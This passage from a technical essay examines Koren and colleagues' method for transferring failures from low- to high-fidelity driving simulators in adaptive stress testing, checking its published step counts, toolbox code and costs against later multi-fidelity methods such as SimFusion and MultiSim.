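When the DRL solver finds the low-fidelity failure, it produces a trained policy as well as a list of actions. The tester can start the high-fidelity search with that policy or with a new network. MCTS and Go-Explore produce only the actions, so after using either of them, the tester has to start with a new network.

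A policy loaded from the low-fidelity simulator already produces crashes there, so it may need little further training if the two simulators behave alike. But in some experiments, Koren and colleagues found that a loaded policy produced no failure where a new one did. They attribute this to the loaded policy's action noise. Training narrows the policy's Gaussian distribution around the actions that worked, so in the high-fidelity simulator it may no longer vary its actions enough to find the different ones needed to cause a crash.

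A small standard deviation can make the policy very unlikely to sample an action that causes a crash. Suppose a crash in the new simulator requires one component of an action to be at least 1 unit above the policy's average. About 16% of samples are high enough if the standard deviation is 1, but only about one in 3.5 million if it is 0.2. Salimans and Chen had described this problem in games, where a policy with too little randomness stopped learning.

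Koren and colleagues advise testers to try the loaded policy first and start from scratch if it finds nothing. The rejection rule limits how long an unsuccessful first attempt runs. One rejection isn't enough to conclude that a failure is spurious, because the policy's narrow noise may have caused the rejection. A tester could also load the network but widen its noise again. This would keep what the network has learned and allow a broader range of actions.

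Either kind of policy starts from a failure in the low-fidelity simulator, which biases the search towards failures that the two simulators share. If the low-fidelity simulator leaves out the part of the driving software that contains a fault, it will rarely produce a demonstration that leads to that fault.

### The published code

The toolbox's code differs from both of Koren's papers. The last release in the changelog of the Stanford Intelligent Systems Lab's *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox* (2020) came out in September 2020, ten months before the transfer paper, and includes a fix for the backward algorithm. The table compares the rules in the transfer paper and its predecessors with those in the AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.backward_algorithm*.

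| | Original, 2018 | Refinement, 2020 | Transfer, 2021 | Toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start moves back when | 20% of rollouts match the demonstration | a few epochs have passed | any rollout fails, or the epochs run out | one rollout matches the demonstration, or the epochs run out |
| Maximum epochs per start | none | small, fixed | fixed | 10 by default |
| First start | end of the demonstration | last step | 10 steps before the end | last step by default |
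| Size of each move | adjustable | 1 step | 4 steps | 1 step |
| Rejection rule | none | none | five moves without a failure | none |

To repeat the transfer method, a tester therefore has to add the larger moves and the rejection rule, though the toolbox does have a setting for starting further from the end.

The code also treats the demonstration's actions differently than the original algorithm does. Salimans and Chen feed some of the actions before the starting point through the network to fill its memory, but exclude them from the update. The toolbox attaches all the earlier actions to each finished rollout and passes the whole sequence to the update, so the network also trains on actions it didn't choose.

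The AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.utils.go_explore_utils* also includes a function that turns the results of an MCTS search into a demonstration. According to a comment in the code, the function should return the best trajectory that ends in a collision. But it sorts the trajectories from lowest total reward to highest and returns the first one with a collision, which is the worst. It also pauses at a leftover debugging command before it checks each trajectory. If the 2020 experiment used this function, refinement of the MCTS failures started from a worse example than necessary.

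## How many expensive simulation steps the transfer method saved

Koren and colleagues tried the transfer method in five case studies in 2021. In four, they paired a simplified version of the crosswalk test with a fuller one and compared the method with a DRL search run in the fuller version from the start. In the fifth, they used NVIDIA's DriveSim without such a comparison.

In the four comparisons, the backward algorithm with a fresh policy took 5% to 44% of the high-fidelity steps that the direct search needed. Loading the low-fidelity policy reduced this to 6% to 34% in the three studies where that was possible. But these percentages leave out the low-fidelity steps, which in two of the studies outnumbered all the steps in the direct search.

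### Four pairs of simulators

In each pair, the low-fidelity simulator lacks something that an engineer might give up for speed. In the time-step study, it advances 0.5 seconds at a time instead of 0.1. In the missing-tracker study, the car has no filter to smooth its noisy measurements, so it reacts to each raw reading.

In the rounded-state study, the low-fidelity simulator rounds every number in its state to one decimal place, which imitates a simulator with slightly different dynamics. This rounding is coarse enough to cancel some accelerations if it applies at every step. For example, a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second who accelerates at 0.4 metres per second squared reaches 1.04 metres per second after a tenth of a second, which rounds back to 1.

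The lidar study has the widest gap between its two simulators. The low-fidelity simulator adds errors directly to the pedestrian's measured position and velocity. The high-fidelity one simulates a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and builds a map of occupied space from the readings. The sensor errors don't carry over, so Koren and colleagues set them to zero and kept only the pedestrian's movements. The solver's action vectors also have different lengths in the two simulators, so a policy network trained in one can't be loaded in the other.

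| | Time step | Rounded state | Missing tracker | Lidar perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity simulator | 0.5 s steps | one decimal place | no noise filter | errors added to measurements |
| High-fidelity simulator | 0.1 s steps | 32-bit numbers | noise filter | simulated lidar and map |
| Low-fidelity steps | 25,600 | 57,200 | 112,000 | 100,000 |
| High-fidelity steps, fresh policy | 19,760 | 13,320 | 18,600 | 6,330 |
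| High-fidelity steps, loaded policy | 15,230 | 2,840 | 2,750 | not possible |
| High-fidelity steps, direct DRL search | 44,800 | 46,800 | 44,800 | 135,000 |
| Final reward, fresh policy | −794.6 | −729.0 | −777.3 | −385.8 |
| Final reward, loaded policy | −745.6 | −815.8 | −785.7 | not possible |
| Final reward, direct DRL search | −819.9 | −819.3 | −800.1 | −511.1 |

Koren's thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, describes the aim as reducing the number of high-fidelity rollouts, but its case studies report simulation steps. Counting rollouts or training iterations would be misleading because the backward algorithm's rollouts vary in length. One that starts ten steps before a crash may take only ten steps, while a full rollout in the first three studies takes up to 50. An iteration of short rollouts can therefore take a fifth as many steps as an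 iteration of full ones.

The transferred failures also scored better than those from the direct search in every study, though sometimes only slightly. But none of the failures in the first three studies looks likely. A total of −800 over 50 steps means an average Mahalanobis distance of 16 per step, whereas a six-number action drawn at random from the disturbance model would average about 2.3. Such unlikely failures are to be expected from searches that stop early. The step counts therefore measure how quickly each search found a failure, and finding the most likely failure would take more work.

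### Counting the low-fidelity steps

To compare the full costs, let L be the number of low-fidelity steps, B the backward algorithm's high-fidelity steps and H the direct search's high-fidelity steps. If one high-fidelity step costs as much as c low-fidelity steps, the transfer costs L + cB and the direct search costs cH. The transfer is cheaper when

c > L / (H − B).

For the time-step study with a fresh policy, this is 25,600 / (44,800 − 19,760), or about 1.0. The other break-even ratios are:

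| | Fresh policy | Loaded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Rounded state | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Missing tracker | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Lidar perception | 0.8 | not possible |

These thresholds are low for a toy simulator paired with an industrial one, but not for every pair. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving systems that run on real research vehicles, and its low-fidelity tests were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than its high-fidelity ones. The missing-tracker transfer would take more time than it saved with a fresh policy at a ratio of 4, and with either policy at 1.8.

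The crosswalk pairs imitate a difference in accuracy, but the less accurate simulator isn't necessarily fast enough to justify using two. Rounding the state, for example, doesn't make a simulator noticeably faster. If a step takes the same time in both versions, the rounded-state transfer needs 70,520 steps with a fresh policy, compared with 46,800 for the direct search.

Even when the transfer method saves computation, the percentage of high-fidelity steps it needs can make the saving look much larger than it is. In the missing-tracker study, the method with a loaded policy needed 6% of the high-fidelity steps that the direct search used. If a high-fidelity step takes ten times as much computation as a low-fidelity one, the method's total computation, including the low-fidelity steps, is 31% of the direct search's. The two percentages are close only at much higher ratios, such as 1,000 to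 1, where the total is 6.4%.

### The DriveSim test

DriveSim is the only case where high-fidelity steps clearly took much longer than low-fidelity ones. Koren and colleagues first trained the solver for 265,450 steps in the AST Toolbox's low-fidelity crosswalk simulator. The backward algorithm then found a failure after 4,060 steps in DriveSim, which took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds a step. If each low-fidelity step took a hundredth of a second, the initial training would have added about 45 minutes.

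At the same pace, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours, and one of 135,000 steps, as in the lidar study, would take about two weeks. But these are extrapolations from other simulators, and without a direct search in DriveSim, nobody knows how many steps one would have needed there.

The experiment showed that the method can find a failure in an industrial simulator within about a working day. However, the system under test was still the simple driving controller, not the kind of driving software that engineers would buy such a simulator to test.

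Sharif and Marijan (2023) later used the DriveSim result as a baseline for their method, ReMAV. They train a model on recordings of a car's normal driving, use its scores to identify situations where the car's behavior seems uncertain, and add small disturbances only in those situations. They report that ReMAV found its first pedestrian collision in 925 steps after 8 hours of training, compared with 4,060 steps and 10 hours for Koren's method.

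Those last two figures are the published DriveSim results, and Sharif and Marijan don't describe rerunning the method. ReMAV's own results come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and from a different car, driven by a neural network that processes camera images. The 925 steps also leave out ReMAV's training, while the 4,060 include all of the backward algorithm's training in DriveSim. Sharif and Marijan say that the frameworks "cannot be equally compared", so the figures aren't evidence that ReMAV is faster.

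### How reliable the step counts are

Koren and colleagues report one result for each search, with no repeated runs and no measure of variance. The high-fidelity simulator seems to have been the same program in the first three studies, so the direct searches there are the closest thing to repeated runs. They took 44,800, 46,800 and 44,800 steps. This similarity is encouraging, but it may only mean that the runs shared a random seed. The transfers can't be compared in this way because they started from different demonstrations.

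Other experiments suggest that luck can greatly affect how many failures a search finds. When Sorokin and colleagues ran the same high-fidelity search six times on an emergency-braking scenario, it found between 32 and 150 failures. They used a different kind of search and a different measure of success, but a spread of almost five to one makes comparing single runs risky. Chance could plausibly produce the fresh policy's advantage of a little over two to one in the time-step and missing-tracker studies, but the lidar study's ratio of 21 to 1 is much harder to explain by chance.

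Koren and colleagues also don't define "steps to failure" precisely enough to tell where the count stops. It could stop at the backward algorithm's first crash, which already yields a complete failure, or only once the algorithm's policy causes a crash from the beginning. The second count would be much higher.

The figures for loaded policies come only from successful attempts, and Koren and colleagues don't say how many others failed.

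Their advice to try the loaded policy first can still make sense. Suppose a failed attempt takes as many steps as a successful one, and the tester then starts again with a fresh policy. Trying the loaded policy first saves steps on average if its chance of success is greater than its step count divided by the fresh policy's. That threshold is about 15% (2,750 / 18,600) in the missing-tracker study and 21% in the rounded-state study. In the time-step study it is 77%, so the loaded policy would have to be quite dependable there.

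Koren and colleagues don't report how many simulation steps it takes to reject a spurious failure. They argue that their rejection rule keeps the number low, but all five case studies found a real failure, and they give no example of a spurious one. A tester who has to reject several candidates before finding a real failure would use extra steps on each, and the break-even ratios above don't include those steps.

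### Failures with no low-fidelity counterpart

A more basic objection is that the transfer method's bias towards failures that both simulators share can hide important ones.

Koren and colleagues reply that AST looks for an instructive failure and doesn't estimate the probability of failure. A biased sample would distort an estimate of how often the car crashes, but an engineer can learn from a single genuine crash wherever the search began.

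This is a good answer for a tester who wants something to fix. It is less convincing as a defence of AST's stated aim of finding the most likely failure, since the low-fidelity simulator may not be able to produce the failure that is most likely in the high-fidelity one. It also doesn't help a tester whose search finds nothing, because the search may have missed the failures that the low-fidelity simulator can't produce.

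Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator, and only 1.7% of them produced a failure in both. The low-fidelity simulator reproduced 11% of the high-fidelity failures for one driving system and 25% for the other. In a scenario where another car cuts in ahead, six searches using only the low-fidelity simulator found no failures that also occurred in the high-fidelity simulator, while searches in the high-fidelity simulator found an average of 129.

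Spurious failures were common too, as only 6.5% and 9.3% of the low-fidelity failures also occurred in high fidelity. According to the paper's text, the low-fidelity simulators missed failures more often than they produced spurious ones, but these percentages imply the opposite. Because so many candidates don't carry over unchanged, the computation spent rejecting those that can't be adapted could matter a lot.

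These numbers probably overstate the problem for Koren's method, because Sorokin's team ran each scenario unchanged in both simulators, while the backward algorithm can alter the disturbances until a near miss becomes a crash. It is unknown how many of the mismatches the algorithm could repair.

### Later ways of combining simulators

Several later methods let the search move between simulators instead of transferring only once. The studies below compare these methods with single-simulator searches or other baselines, but not with Koren's method.

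Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, criticise the one-way transfer for limiting how much information the simulators can share. Their algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It switches to the high-fidelity simulator after enough steps with familiar state-action pairs, and returns to the low-fidelity one when it reaches unfamiliar pairs. It also uses what it learns in high fidelity to correct its low-fidelity model, so later low-fidelity searches start from better information.

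They tested the two-way method on a four-by-four grid, where the solver tries to block or hit another agent on its way to a goal. The high-fidelity version has puddles where moves succeed only 20% of the time, and the low-fidelity version ignores their effect. Over 25 trials, the two-way method initially found up to about six times as many failures per sample as a search using only the high-fidelity simulator, but the advantage disappeared once the algorithm had learned the grid. The method also needs a manageable list of separate states and actions, which a crosswalk with continuously varying positions and accelerations doesn't have.

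Bayesian optimisation is another way to decide when to use a high-fidelity simulator. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, use a statistical model to predict how close each untried test will come to breaking a safety rule. The model treats the high-fidelity result as a multiple of the low-fidelity result plus a correction, and it estimates the multiplier and the correction from the tests run so far. For each new test, the algorithm chooses the settings and simulator that are predicted to give the most information per unit of computation.

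On three standard control tasks with 15 random seeds each, this reduced the number of high-fidelity experiments by about 10% to 24%. Shahrooei's team assumed that a high-fidelity experiment took five times as much computation as a low-fidelity one. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, a follow-up by Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), used ratios of 2.6 to 27.2, based on measured running times and adjusted for how similar the simulators' trajectories were.

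The follow-up covered five tasks, including highway driving, merging and roundabouts. The transfer method needed between 3% and 70% less computation per confirmed failure than Bayesian optimisation in the high-fidelity simulator alone, depending on the task and on whether the method used two or three simulators. But for the same number of tests, the high-fidelity search found more failures in four of the five tasks. The method therefore suits a tester with limited computing resources better than one who wants as many failures as possible from a fixed number of tests.

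These searches are also much smaller than Koren's. Each covers four to nine numbers that describe a test, such as the starting positions and speeds of nearby cars. In the crosswalk test, the solver chooses six numbers at each of 50 steps, or 300 in all. Bayesian optimisation usually becomes less effective as the number of choices grows.

SimFusion, the method behind the comparison of 592 scenarios, trains a classifier on those results to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. If the predicted likelihood of agreement is high enough, the scenario runs in low fidelity, and otherwise it runs in high fidelity. Over six runs per configuration, Sorokin and colleagues found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures with SimFusion as with high-fidelity testing alone, using 31% fewer high-fidelity simulations.

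They also counted the time spent collecting training data, which Koren's percentages leave out. In the emergency-braking scenario, including it raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 seconds to 62, still less than half of the roughly 142 seconds for high-fidelity testing alone. The 62-second average spreads the collection time over six searches, so a tester who ran only one would save less time.

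MultiSim aims to reduce spurious failures rather than computation. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, run every test in two simulators, without assuming that either is more accurate, and favour roads on which the car strays from its lane by similar amounts in both. To check a failure, they rerun the test five times in a third simulator and accept the failure only if the car fails every time.

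Across three lane-keeping systems, about 70% of MultiSim's failures passed this check, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches two simulators separately and 47% for searches in one simulator. The last comparison somewhat favours MultiSim, because failures from single-simulator searches had to recur in two further simulators, with ten repeats in total instead of five.

Running every test twice would make little sense with DriveSim, because the goal is to use the computationally demanding simulator as little as possible. Requiring both runs to agree would also discard any failure that only the more detailed simulator can reproduce, such as one caused by the lidar software.
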